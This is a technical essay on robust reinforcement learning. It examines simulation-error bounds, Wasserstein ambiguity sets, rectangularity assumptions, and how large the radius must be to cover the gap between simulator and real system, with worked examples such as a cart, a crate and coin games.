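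The simulator may still be informative at that point. Suppose the reward is s, clipped to [0, 1]. The real system then takes 37 steps to reach the maximum reward, and the true difference in return is 6.7, which is large enough to make the simulator a poor one but far below 76.

The bound fails here because it lets the error in the reward grow past the largest possible reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the same fault in the older bound based on total variation. If simulated and real next-state distributions differ by at most τ in total variation and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the older result limits the error in return to γτ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.1 that is 38. Its proof lets the simulator misplace a further tenth of the probability at every step, so after ten steps it has misplaced all of it and it carries on. Lobel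 and Parr instead track how much probability the two systems still have in common. At least (1 − τ)ᵗ remains after t steps, which leads to

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − τ)),

or 13.1 with these numbers. The limit never exceeds the maximum return. They also give a pair of systems that attains it. In one, a state with reward 1 leads back to itself for ever, and in the other it leaks into a worthless state with probability τ per step.

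A similar repair works for W1. After n steps the expected reward is wrong by at most the smaller of L_r ε(1 + … + L_Pⁿ⁻¹) and 1, and this smaller value can go into the discounted sum. For L_P = 1.05 the sum is 6.7, which equals the true difference in the example. The repaired sum is finite for any L_P, but it isn't always useful. For L_P = 2 it is 14.9 out of a possible 20, and the system with the cut-off reward attains that value too.

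### Contact

Collisions and latches can make L_P infinite. For example, a spring-loaded gate at 0.5 on the cart's track could throw any cart that passes through it another 20 centimetres to the right. Under a full command of 0.1, a cart starting at 0.399 stops at 0.499, while one starting at 0.401 goes through the gate and stops at 0.701. The distance between the carts grows from 2 millimetres to 20.2 centimetres, a ratio of 101, and closer starting points on either side of 0.4 make the ratio arbitrarily large.

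If noise makes the length of the push vary with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the average landing point changes smoothly with the starting point instead of jumping, and L_P is finite. But L_P is still about 9, and the bound is usable only when it is less than 1.053.

The gate also increases the radius. If the simulator places the gate at 0.51 m instead of 0.50 m, fully pushed carts that start between 0.40 m and 0.41 m land 0.2 m apart in the two systems. The largest W1 error is therefore 0.2 m, twenty times the error in the gate's position.

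### A game with ten coins

Neufeld and Sester compare their bound on the gap between the optimal and the robust value with the actual gap in a betting game. A player repeatedly tosses ten coins and sees the number of heads. Before each toss, the player may bet one dollar that the next number will be higher or lower, or not bet. A tie pays nothing. The coins are fair and the simulator is exact, so the gap comes entirely from guarding against simulator error that does not exist.

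The next toss doesn't depend on the last one, so L_P = 0 and errors do not compound. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.45, their theorem limits the gap to (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) = 1.45ε/0.55, about 2.64ε, from every starting count. They compute the robust values with a learning algorithm and plot the gap alongside this bound for several radii and starting counts.

The game is small enough to check by hand for a W1 ball. At very small radii, the binomial probabilities give:

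| Heads in the last toss | Optimal value | Gap at small radii | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 1.59ε | 2.64ε |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.45ε | 2.64ε |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.80ε | 2.64ε |

The bound is loosest after five heads, where the player does best not to bet and so has no immediate reward for the adversary to reduce. Elsewhere the bound is loose because it ignores that losing the current bet often leaves the player at an extreme count, from which the next bet is nearly certain to win.

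At larger radii the bound is uninformative. A player who never bets earns 0 however the coins land, so the robust value is at least 0 and the gap cannot exceed the optimal value. The bound passes that limit at ε = 0.15 after five heads and at ε = 0.52 after no heads. Admitting coins that land heads 55% of the time requires a radius of 0.5, so the bound is almost uninformative for a fairly modest bias, even with heavy discounting and no compounding.

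### Errors that do not reach the return

The uniform radius has to cover the worst state and action. The misplaced gate makes it 0.2, even though a cart that starts at 0.3 and heads for the mark never touches the gate. The occupancy-weighted bound avoids this looseness, but it requires knowing either which states the policy visits in the real system or how steep the real value function is.

For recorded data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the bound that uses the model's average error over the data instead of its largest error. This version adds a second term for the divergence between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. The second term is small when the two policies are similar. If the evaluated policy heads for the gate and the data contain no examples of that, the term is large and the bound is of little use.

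Harmless errors in visited states, such as a wrong heading for a quadcopter rewarded only for its position, increase W1 but not d_f, which measures the discrepancy only along the value function. Zhou and colleagues still describe W1 as easier to interpret and often sufficient in practice.

An existing d_f cannot be reused if the operator later mounts a camera that has to face its target, whereas a W1 radius still holds and needs only a new Lipschitz constant. A planner also cannot use d_f to define the ambiguity set in advance, because d_f depends on the value function that planning is supposed to produce.

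### Metres and radians

A ground metric for a wheeled robot has to add a distance in metres to an angle in radians. Let the distance between two states be the difference in position plus w times the difference in heading, so that w says how many metres count as much as one radian. Suppose the simulator misses by 0.01 metres and 0.02 radians, and that the value function changes by at most 2 per metre and 10 per radian. Both the radius and L_V depend on w:

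| w, metres per radian | Radius ε | L_V | Bound on the one-step change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 57.3 | 1.16 | 2 | 2.3 |

The last row repeats the second with the heading recorded in degrees and the numbers added as before. The robot is the same, but the bound is nearly eight times as large. The best weight is 5, the ratio of the two slopes, which makes the bound exactly 2 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.02. But finding that weight requires knowing roughly what the value function looks like beforehand, and the best weight changes with the task.

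The choice of metric can determine whether the bound is finite. In one example system, the next position is 0.9 times the position plus 0.5 times the velocity, and the next velocity is 0.9 times the velocity. If the metric weights a unit of velocity the same as a unit of position, L_P is 1.4, and the series diverges for γ = 0.95. If it weights velocity ten times as heavily, L_P is 0.95 and the series converges. With this second metric and a reward equal to the position, an error of 0.01 in the position equation gives a bound of 1.9, while the true effect is 1.3. The same error in the velocity equation counts as 0.1 because of the heavier weight, so the bound is 19, while the true effect is 4.3.

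### Next states that physics forbids

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within its radius, including those the real dynamics cannot produce. For the cart at the mark, excluding landings more than ten centimetres from the prediction cuts the worst-case loss from 0.041 to 0.01, so about three quarters of the original figure came from landings that cannot happen.

Neufeld and Sester describe a cleaner case of the same remedy, in which the state is a list of the last h values of a time series, such as daily prices. Tomorrow's list repeats h − 1 of today's entries and adds one. An unrestricted ball would let the adversary change past prices, so they put the ball around the distribution of the new entry and keep the others fixed. Their theorem still applies.

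Each exclusion adds an assumption about the real system, and the guarantee does not cover cases where that assumption fails. For example, a cart may well travel more than ten centimetres if another cart can hit it, and a list of past values may change if a sensor reports late.

### One friction coefficient

Rectangularity lets the adversary combine dynamics that cannot occur together. Consider a robot that alternately pushes a crate and lets it slide to a stop. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.3, at which every push and slide goes perfectly. The real coefficient is between 0.2 and 0.4 and is the same across the floor. At 0.4 each push falls short, which costs 1, and at 0.2 each slide goes too far, which also costs 1.

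If the first step is a push and γ is 0.9, the discounted cost is 5.26 at a friction of 0.4 and 4.74 at 0.2. A rectangular adversary uses 0.4 for the pushes and 0.2 for the slides, which raises the cost to 10. This overestimate can lead to a worse plan. If lifting the crate costs 0.6 at every step, for a discounted total of 6, the rectangular planner lifts it, although pushing is cheaper at every friction the floor could have.

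The coin game has the same flaw. The adversary may use different sets of coins after low and high counts, so it can make the player's bets fail in both cases. A single set of biased coins would favour the player's bets in one of the two cases.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) says that real systems rarely satisfy the independence assumption and that policies computed under it are very conservative. Its example is a pendulum of unknown mass and rod length. The main robust learning algorithms already describe the uncertainty by these two numbers, but they still let the adversary pick a new mass and length at every step, so this description alone doesn't solve the problem.

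### Why planners keep rectangularity

Without rectangularity, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating its worst-case cost is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof from Goh and colleagues that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem. The example has n states, no actions, and a reward of 1 in the starting state only. The adversary chooses probabilities for a given set of allowed transitions, and its choices in different states are linked because the probabilities leading into each state must sum to one. To minimize the return, it stays away from the start for as long as possible. The return can be as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some route visits every state once before coming back to the start, so computing the worst case would also determine whether such a route, a Hamiltonian cycle,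 exists.

Rectangularity is also close to the weakest assumption under which the recursion is correct. Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact set of kernels, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value for all rewards, starting distributions and discounts only if the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular. For convex sets with at least two states and two actions, there is always one policy that is best from every starting distribution exactly when the set is s-rectangular. If the crate is modelled with a single friction coefficient, the best policy in some tasks will therefore depend on where the run begins.

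The rectangular set can also be defended on physical grounds, because the independent choices may be real if the dynamics change during operation. Grand-Clément considers an adversary who picks a new kernel from a given set at every step, after seeing the current state and action. A stationary policy's worst return is then its worst return over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the given set. On a floor with wet and dry patches, the crate's cost of 10 is a fair worst case. I expect few floors to be wet exactly where the robot brakes, but a planner who cannot rule it out is right to use the rectangular set.

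Zouitine and colleagues assume that the physical parameters drift by at most a fixed amount per step. If the crate's friction can change by 0.01 per step, going from 0.2 to 0.4 takes twenty steps, so the adversary can no longer alternate between those values from one step to the next. Adding the current parameters to the state restores a Bellman equation whose repeated updates converge, but the robot must then observe the friction. If it can't, there may be no optimal stationary policy, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. To compensate, one of their algorithms also gives the policy the previous state and action, from which it can partly infer the parameters.

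### Sets with shared factors or a limited number of deviations

Several papers look for ambiguity sets that link the states and remain solvable. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the general tradeoff, in which giving the adversary fewer independent choices makes the value less conservative but the problem harder. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses sets described by underlying parameters because they can be narrower, even though the problem is harder.

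Goyal and Grand-Clément introduced r-rectangular sets in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). Each next-state distribution is a mixture of r common distributions, called factors, with known weights for each state and action. The adversary chooses each factor independently, and each choice affects every state that uses that factor. A coin game with one unknown set of coins has this form with r = 1.

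The original work claimed that such sets are tractable. Grand-Clément shows that this holds only when rewards do not depend on the next state. Otherwise, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with one factor, and the best policy may have to depend on the history. In a two-state betting game where one unknown coin always decides the next state, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33 for γ = 0.9, while a policy that bets according to one early outcome guarantees −2.66.

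When rewards do not depend on the next state, the problem is tractable, but an r-rectangular set offers no gain over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing it, because both give the same worst case. For a given value function, making a factor worse hurts every state that uses it, so the adversary never has to trade off one state against another. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) allows shared factors in one part of the state space and s-rectangular choices in the rest. Grand-Clément finds that a rectangular set gives the same worst case for this class too, and suggests that it may be easier to use the rectangular set directly.

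The k-rectangular sets reduce the pessimism. In their best-known example, "lightning does not strike twice", the adversary can depart from the simulator only a fixed number of times in a run. With three departures, the crate's worst-case cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 10. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state and solves an ordinary rectangular problem. In general, a set is k-rectangular if the adversary's past choices can leave at most k different sets of options for later states, so the enlarged problem has at most k versions of each state.

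This method assumes that the decision maker sees which transition probabilities the adversary used, not just the resulting state. One push reveals the friction if the crate slides without randomness, but if the slide is partly random, a short one could be due to high friction or chance, so the robot cannot keep the count that its policy needs. The general k-rectangular theory also covers only runs of fixed length in which no state occurs twice.

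## Statistical results on how large the radius must be

The guarantees from a Wasserstein ball hold only if the real kernel lies inside it, so the planner needs to know how far the ball's centre may be from the truth. Suppose the operator of the cart runs it on the real track, records N transitions and centres the ball on them. The recorded distribution differs from the true one only because N is finite, and the radius can shrink as data accumulate. If the operator draws the N transitions from the simulator instead, even a million of them reveal only the simulator's distribution, which is a centimetre off. By the triangle inequality,

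W1(real, data) ≤ W1(real, simulator) + W1(simulator, data),

and more simulated data reduce only the last term.

### Sampling error and dimension

For the sampling error, Yang uses a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. Let μ be the true distribution of a disturbance in d dimensions, and let μ_N put weight 1/N on each of N independent draws from it. The theorem requires light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖w‖^q) is finite for some q above 1. For radii up to 1, the probability that W1(μ, μ_N) exceeds ε is then at most

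c₁ exp(−c₂Nε²) for d = 1, and c₁ exp(−c₂Nε^d) for d ≥ 3,

with an extra logarithmic factor for d = 2. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the tails. Setting the probability equal to an acceptable risk β and solving for the radius gives, for d ≥ 3 and enough data,

ε = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/d).

The radius falls as N to the power −1/d, where N is the number of samples and d is the dimension. Halving it takes 8 times the data in three dimensions and 4,096 times in twelve.

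A better proof would not remove this dependence. To turn a uniform distribution on the unit cube into a distribution on N points, all the mass has to travel at least as far as the nearest of those points. Balls of radius r around N points cover at most a fraction N v_d r^d of the cube, where v_d is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball. The average distance to the nearest point is therefore at least d/(d + 1) × (N v_d)^(−1/d), wherever the points are. In one dimension, random fluctuations matter more than the spacing, so the first row of the table gives the average W1 distance instead:

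| Dimension | W1 with 1,000 samples | W1 with 1,000,000 samples | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.01 | about 0.0003 | 4 times |
| 3 | at least 0.047 | at least 0.0047 | 8 times |
| 6 | at least 0.21 | at least 0.065 | 64 times |
| 12 | at least 0.51 | at least 0.28 | 4,096 times |

With a million samples from a twelve-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a Wasserstein ball must have a radius of at least 0.28 to contain the true distribution.

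(For W_p with p above 1, Yang prints a radius that falls as N to the power −p/d in high dimensions. That is too fast, because W_p is never smaller than W1. The original inequality limits the p-th power of the distance, so the radius needs a p-th root.)

*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed also grows like ε^(−d) for linear systems with quadratic costs. For small radii, the robust policy's excess cost in the real system grows at most linearly with the radius. So in twelve dimensions, halving the limit on the excess cost also requires about 4,096 times as much data.

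### One confidence level for all time steps

Yang's Theorem 3 shows that, with probability at least 1 − β over the recorded data, the real return of the robust policy is at least its robust value, simultaneously for all starting states and for runs of any length. The risk β therefore does not accumulate over the steps of a run, even if there are thousands.

Let V be the robust value function and suppose that the ball contains μ. The average of V under μ is then at least its worst-case average, so one real step followed by V is worth at least V(s). Applying the same inequality at the next state, and then at the one after that, gives

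E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) ] ≥ V(s).

As k grows, the last term on the left goes to zero and the remaining terms converge to the real return. The only uncertain event is whether the ball contains μ, and the data determine this before the first step.

Yang attributes the result to the contraction property of the Bellman operator. That property makes the remainder vanish, but a single confidence level is enough only because all steps share one disturbance distribution. The theorem also assumes exact equations of motion and independent disturbances. If the track's slope changes along its length, the disturbances recorded on the left and right halves have different distributions, and a ball around the pooled data might not contain either distribution.

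### A separate ball for every state and action

Without a shared disturbance, each state-action pair has its own unknown distribution and needs its own data. Suppose the operator divides the cart's track into 200 one-centimetre cells and allows 21 commands. This gives 4,200 balls, and the guarantee requires every ball to contain its true distribution. By the union bound, the probability that at least one ball fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so limiting each to β/4,200 keeps the overall failure probability at most β.

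This correction has a limited effect on the radius because β enters only through a logarithm. For β = 0.05 and c₁ = 1, the logarithm rises from 3.0 to 11.3, which nearly doubles the radius in one dimension and increases it by about 12% in twelve dimensions. The greater burden is collecting N samples 4,200 times.

Continuous states require a larger radius, because almost every state the cart visits lies between states with data. If the nearest data come from a state a distance h away, the radius must grow by L_P h. For the cart, L_P is 1, so one-centimetre cells can add up to a centimetre, as much as the simulator's error. No finite L_P exists at the spring-loaded gate, and data from one side of the threshold give no information about the other.

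Halving the whole radius in d dimensions therefore requires cells half as wide in every direction, so there are 2^d times as many cells, and each needs 2^d times as many samples. The total number of samples grows by a factor of 4^d, which is about 17 million in twelve dimensions.

### Choosing the radius by performance

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the unknown distribution. Yang notes that one can work them out from Fournier and Guillin's proof but that the result is often conservative, and recommends the bootstrap or cross-validation instead. (The footnote says that conservative constants make the radius smaller than necessary, but they make it larger.)

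In cross-validation, the planner holds out part of the data, computes a robust policy from the rest for each of several radii, and keeps the radius whose policy performs best on the held-out part. In the bootstrap, the planner draws many artificial data sets from the recorded one and can then look for the smallest radius at which the policy achieves the promised return often enough on the data left out of each draw.

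Yang's investment experiment shows why performance and coverage may require different radii. In each period, an investor divides their wealth between consumption, a safe asset that returns 1.02 and a risky asset whose return is normal with mean 1.08 and standard deviation 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9. The planner sees only N sampled returns and builds a W1 ball around them. A larger radius made the real cost more likely to stay within the guaranteed cost. As the radius grew, the real cost first fell and then rose. For N = 20, it was lowest at a radius of about 0.02.

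That ball is too small to contain the true distribution reliably. The W1 distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means, and the average of 20 such returns differs from the true mean by more than 0.044 in 5% of samples. A ball that contains the true distribution with 95% confidence therefore needs a radius of at least 0.044, more than twice the radius that performed best.

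With 10 samples, the robust policy's cost was 8% lower than that of the policy planned on the empirical distribution alone, and the advantage shrank as the sample size N grew. For this comparison, Yang picked the radius that did best under the true distribution, which a real investor does not know. Choosing the radius by cross-validation would probably reduce the cost by less than 8%.

Cross-validation has two other limitations. It selects the radius by how well the resulting policy performs, so the confidence level in Theorem 3 does not apply to that radius. And if all the data come from the simulator, the held-out data have the same systematic error as the rest.

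### Planning on the raw data

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) compares planning over the ball with planning directly on the empirical distribution, for disturbance models. Because the sampling error vanishes with enough data, the empirical approach finds nearly optimal policies as N grows, but its predictions of how well those policies will perform remain unreliable.

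Theorem 8 gives an example with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. The probability that the real result is at least as good as the empirical plan predicts is exactly 0.5 for every odd N. For even N, it is 0.75 at N = 2 and falls towards 0.5 as N grows. Tossing a fair coin N times gives the same probabilities. If heads pays 1 and tails 0, and the predicted average payoff is the observed share of heads, the prediction is too high whenever more than half the tosses are heads. The probability that it is not too high is 0.69 for four tosses and 0.66 for six.

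Ramani also shows that the example requires at least three samples to get the loss below 1 with more than 75% confidence. So the promise is most reliable at N = 2, but two samples are too few for a reliably good policy. This conflict is real, though the example is artificial. In practice, it matters more that extra data do not make the promise trustworthy.

Having a choice of actions makes overestimation more likely, because the planner favours whichever action was lucky in the sample. Yang refers to this effect by its name in decision analysis, the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten separate fair coins are each tossed an odd number of times, and the planner picks the one with the most heads. The value it predicts will be too high unless all ten coins came up heads less than half the time, which has a probability of about 0.001.

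A Wasserstein ball corrects this by lowering the estimated probability of heads. If heads and tails are a distance of 1 apart, a W1 ball of radius 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.1. For one coin tossed 100 times, the true probability of heads is then at least the lowered estimate with probability 0.98.

Ramani proves that the robust plan can be both honest and nearly optimal. Whenever the ball contains μ, the promise holds, and the policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most 2εΔ, where

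Δ = R_max/(1 − γ)² + L_r/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)).

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and L_P here is the Lipschitz constant of the known dynamics in both the state and the disturbance. For d ≥ 3, the number of samples that guarantees a loss of at most x is proportional to (2Δ/x)^d.

For γ = 0.95, L_P = 0.9 and R_max = L_r = 1, the first term of Δ is 400 and the second is 138. The first term comes from Ramani's general framework, which covers many distances and accounts for both the size and the steepness of a function. It is unnecessary for a W1 ball because the dual form of W1 involves only steepness. Dropping it reduces the bound on the loss by a factor of 3.9. Because the sample size contains Δ^d, dropping the term also reduces the required data by a factor of 59 in three dimensions and about 12 million in twelve.

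### Measuring the error along one function

W1 shrinks slowly in high dimensions as samples are added, because it is the largest error over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Zhou and colleagues get faster rates by using d_f, the kernel error along a single function f, and setting f to the real optimal value function V*. Since V* does not depend on the data, its average over N independent samples at a given state and action has a typical error proportional to 1/√N in any dimension.

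The W1 distance between a sample and the true distribution can be much larger than the error in the average of a single fixed function. On the twelve-dimensional unit cube, a 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most √12 ≈ 3.5, so its standard deviation is at most 1.7 and a million samples determine its average to within about 0.002. The W1 distance for the same sample is at least 0.28. The simulated value function V̂* cannot replace V* in this argument, because it depends on the samples and may be high exactly where they are too frequent by chance.

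For disturbance models, d_f is the largest error over all states and actions, and each state-action pair gives a different function of the disturbance. Zhou and colleagues obtain the 1/√N rate for discounted problems under additional uniform regularity conditions. Such conditions help because, if neighbouring states and actions give nearly the same function, controlling the error on a finite grid of these functions is enough, and the union bound over the grid again adds only a logarithmic term.

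If the kernel itself is unknown, they divide the state space into M cells, count the observed transitions between cells under each of finitely many actions, and solve the resulting finite model. Theorem 3.3 covers independent samples, with n transitions for every cell and action. The average loss from using the resulting policy in the real system is at most a constant times

h + √( log(M × number of actions) / n ),

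where h is the largest diameter of a cell. The theorem requires a bounded reward that is Lipschitz in the state, and a kernel with γL_P below 1. For a fixed partition, the second term falls like 1/√n, but the first stays until the cells get smaller.

Theorem 3.1 covers data from a single long run in which the system takes random actions. The run must visit every cell in the long term, and time averages must converge exponentially fast, which rules out runs that stay in one region for long periods. The sampling term becomes √(log(M × number of actions)/N)/κ, where κ is the long-run frequency of the rarest combination of cell and action. When all combinations are about equally common, 1/κ is proportional to M. With κN observations of a cell and action, it should be possible to estimate an average to within about 1/√(κN), so part of the 1/κ factor probably comes from the proof rather than from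 the use of a single run.

In d dimensions, M cells can have a diameter proportional to M to the power −1/d. Ignoring logarithms and keeping the number of actions fixed, the methods compare as follows:

| What the data must determine | Samples for accuracy x | Data needed to halve x when d = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One disturbance distribution, in W1 | x^(−d) | 4,096 times |
| A distribution for each cell and action, in W1 | x^(−2d) | 17 million times |
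| The average of V* for each cell and action, independent samples | x^(−(d+2)) | 16,384 times |
| The same, from a single run | x^(−(2d+2)) | 67 million times |
| The average of V* under one disturbance distribution, with extra regularity | x^(−2) | 4 times |

For a fixed accuracy, the number of samples grows with the dimension, as the table shows. Zhou and colleagues remark that their sample complexity improves as the dimension rises. This is true for a fixed number of cells, because the cells become larger and the target accuracy looser.

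The faster rates bound the loss of a policy planned on the estimated model alone, so they don't give the planner a lower bound on the return that can be computed from the data. A small ball might still give one in high dimensions. Yang's derivation requires the ball's worst case to be no better than the average under μ for only one function, the robust value function, which can hold even when μ lies outside the ball. But that function also depends on the data, so the simple 1/√N argument does not apply to it.

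### When the radius is given

Much of the research on sample complexity in robust reinforcement learning treats the radius as fixed and studies how many simulator samples are needed to learn the best robust policy for that radius. The learner does not know the centre of the ball and must estimate it. These results do not help to choose the radius, and Ramani points out that they are not comparable with guarantees about the ordinary return in the real system.

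The first such bound for Wasserstein sets, by their own account, comes from Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They consider finitely many states and actions, runs of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action on request. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it draws fresh samples for every state and action, builds a ball around the empirical distribution and applies the robust Bellman equation. Fresh samples make the value function from the later steps independent of the current estimate, which saves a factor equal to the number of states compared with earlier bounds for other kinds of ball. For W1, a robust loss of at most x requires, up to logarithms,

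|S| |A| H⁵ (B + ε)² / (ε² x²)

samples in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and B is the largest distance between two states.

The bound grows without limit as ε approaches 0, even though the problem then becomes an ordinary one, for which about |S| |A| H⁴/x² samples are enough. The factor (B + ε)²/ε² seems to be an artifact of the proof. In the dual form, the learner must estimate the average of min_y [V(y) + λd(x,y)] over the predicted points x. Xu and colleagues allow this minimum to grow with λ, which can be as large as H/ε in their analysis. But y = x is always allowed, so the minimum never exceeds V(x) and lies between 0 and H for every λ. If the same argument uses this range, the bound depends on the radius only through a logarithm.

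The algorithm was tested on a gambler who bets on coin tosses and tries to reach 50 dollars within 50 bets. The simulator's coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Policies trained with larger radii won more often when the test coin's probability of heads was 0.5 or less, while the non-robust policy was best at 0.6. The learned policies approached the robust optimum as the number of samples per state and action rose from 100 to 5,000. To guarantee a result within 0.1 of the best winning probability, the theorem would require more than 5 billion samples per state and action, even without the factor for the radius. In these tests, robustness changed the policy only if the ambiguity ball included coins for which a different way of betting is better. When the simulator's coin was strongly biased towards heads, a radius of 0.2 made no difference.

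According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), robust problems with different types of uncertainty set are fundamentally different, and results for one type may not solve another. *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) derives the best possible rates for learning the robust value function uniformly over all states in a continuous space. It assumes that the dynamics are known but the noise distribution is not, and it covers Wasserstein sets and a family of divergences. The results hold whether or not the adversary sees the current action before choosing the noise.

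For long-run average rewards, the radius affects how hard learning is. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats Wasserstein sets separately from divergence sets because a Wasserstein adversary can move mass to states to which the simulator assigns zero probability. This makes the starting state matter less. In a W1 ball of radius ε, the adversary can send a fraction ε/B of the mass to the worst state at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting in the best state rather than the worst then adds at most B/ε to the total reward, and this bound shrinks as the radius grows.

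Other average-reward results need a small radius. The convergence analysis in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that every policy can reach every state under the simulator, and it requires a radius small enough that this remains true for every kernel in the ball. One of the conditions is ε < d_min b/(2m), where d_min is the smallest distance between two states, m is a number of steps after which every state has positive probability under every policy, and b is the smallest of those probabilities. With 200 one-centimetre cells, b is at most 1/200, and m is at least 20 if the cart needs 20 steps to cross the track. The radius must then be below about 1.3 micrometres, but the simulator is wrong by a centimetre.

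### Data from the wrong distribution

Ramani's Theorem 7 deals with a planner who collects samples from a proxy, such as a simulator, and deploys the policy in a system with a different disturbance distribution. If the ball contains the proxy's distribution, the policy's loss in the real system is at most

(2ε + m) Δ/(1 − γ),

where m is the distance between the proxy's distribution and the real one, in a measure that never exceeds W1. The statistical part, 2ε, can shrink to zero as the planner draws more samples. The mismatch part, m, does not depend on the number of samples at all.

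The split is useful, but the constant is very large. With the same numbers as before, Δ/(1 − γ) is about 10,800. Returns span a range of 20 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative unless 2ε + m is below 0.002. For W1, the substitution argument behind the value-error bound gives

2(ε + m) L_r/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P))

instead. If ε and m are both 0.01, this is 5.5, compared with 323 from Theorem 7. With unlimited simulated data it falls to 2.8 and stays there.

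Ramani cites a result that, in finite problems and without additional assumptions, no method can generally bring the error below the distance between the two distributions. The same work achieves a smaller error by first letting the policy explore the real system and then adjusting the policy. If the cart's stopping position varies with a standard deviation of one millimetre, ten real steps are enough to estimate the one-centimetre offset to within about a third of a millimetre.

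## Measurements of the gap between simulator and real data

To set the radius from measurements, an operator needs the W1 distance between P*(·|s,a) and P̂(·|s,a) at every state and action. Sampling from P̂ is easy because a program can put the simulated cart at exactly the same position and repeat the same command a million times. On the real track, the operator gets at most one landing point for each state and action, because a cart that received a command of −0.0481 at 0.2137 metres will almost never receive that command at that position again. One landing point isn't enough to tell whether the cart always lands there or does so one time in ten.

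*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a high-fidelity simulator such as Gazebo or PyBullet in place of the real system, so any state is easy to repeat. But the distance from that simulator to the real system remains unknown, and by the triangle inequality, the radius may have to grow by that full distance. Work with real data, where states are harder to repeat, has to estimate something other than the distance at a single state and action.

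### Paired next states

One option is to put the simulator into each recorded state, apply the recorded action, and measure how far its next state is from the real one. Pairing the two next states is a coupling, so for a given state and action the average distance between them is at least W1. If the simulator is deterministic, the average equals W1. If both systems are noisy, the average overestimates W1. For example, if the simulator is perfect and the two next positions vary independently with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the average distance between them is 1.13 centimetres, although W1 is zero.

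With one pair per state, only the average over many states is reliable. That average suits the occupancy-weighted value-error bound if the data come from the policy the operator will deploy, but it doesn't limit the largest error. The simulator also has to start from the true state, which for a walking robot usually requires motion capture.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, apply the paired argument to two wheeled vehicles that navigate together. The policy chooses from a short list of moves, such as 20 centimetres ahead, and a feedback controller on each vehicle carries out the chosen move. They assume that W1 is at most ε at every state and action once the controller is included, and derive the usual bound γL_V ε/(1 − γ). Their appendix correctly proves that the paired distance is an upper bound on W1, but the main text reverses the inequality.

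What they measure is the mean displacement or turn for each move:

| Move | Simulation | Real, with feedback control | Real, with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full step ahead | 0.20 m | 0.194 m | 0.134 m |
| Half step back | −0.10 m | −0.095 m | −0.070 m |
| Left turn | 0.15 rad | 0.147 rad | 0.135 rad |

The controller clearly makes the moves more faithful, but a difference between means is only a lower bound on W1, and the theorem needs an upper bound. The vehicle could drift five centimetres sideways on every forward step and still produce the results in the first row. The small reported spread, about two millimetres, makes large errors in the distance travelled unlikely, but it does not rule out errors in the other coordinates or in places where no trials were run.

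### One coordinate at a time

In one dimension, W1 is easy to compute. With equally many simulated and real values, one sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences between values of equal rank. For a robot with many joints, doing this for each joint separately and averaging the results misses differences in how the joints move together.

The average of the one-dimensional distances can be zero even when the joint distributions differ. Suppose two legs each swing to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simulator they always swing in the same direction, and in reality they always swing in opposite directions. Each leg has the same distribution in both systems, so both one-dimensional distances are zero. Turning the simulated joint distribution into the real one requires moving all the mass 2 units, so the joint distance is 2.

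Averaging the one-dimensional distances also understates errors concentrated in a few coordinates. If one robot joint out of twelve is off by 0.12 radians and the others are exact, the average is 0.01, while the W1 distance between the full distributions is at least 0.12. Apart from sampling noise, the average is never larger than the distance between the full distributions, because any way of moving one full distribution onto the other moves each coordinate, on average, at least as far as that coordinate's own W1.

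### Pooled runs

Pooling all the states of a run into one sample removes the need to match starting states, but it discards which state led to which. Suppose a simulated wheel and a real wheel start at the same angle, and at each step the simulated wheel turns a tenth of a turn clockwise while the real one turns a tenth anticlockwise. Both visit the same ten angles equally often, so the distance between the pooled samples is zero, even though every one-step prediction is wrong by a fifth of a turn.

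Pooled data can also overstate the one-step error. In the linear system with L_P = 0.9, one-step errors of 0.01 accumulate over a long run to a pooled distance near 0.1, ten times the radius needed.

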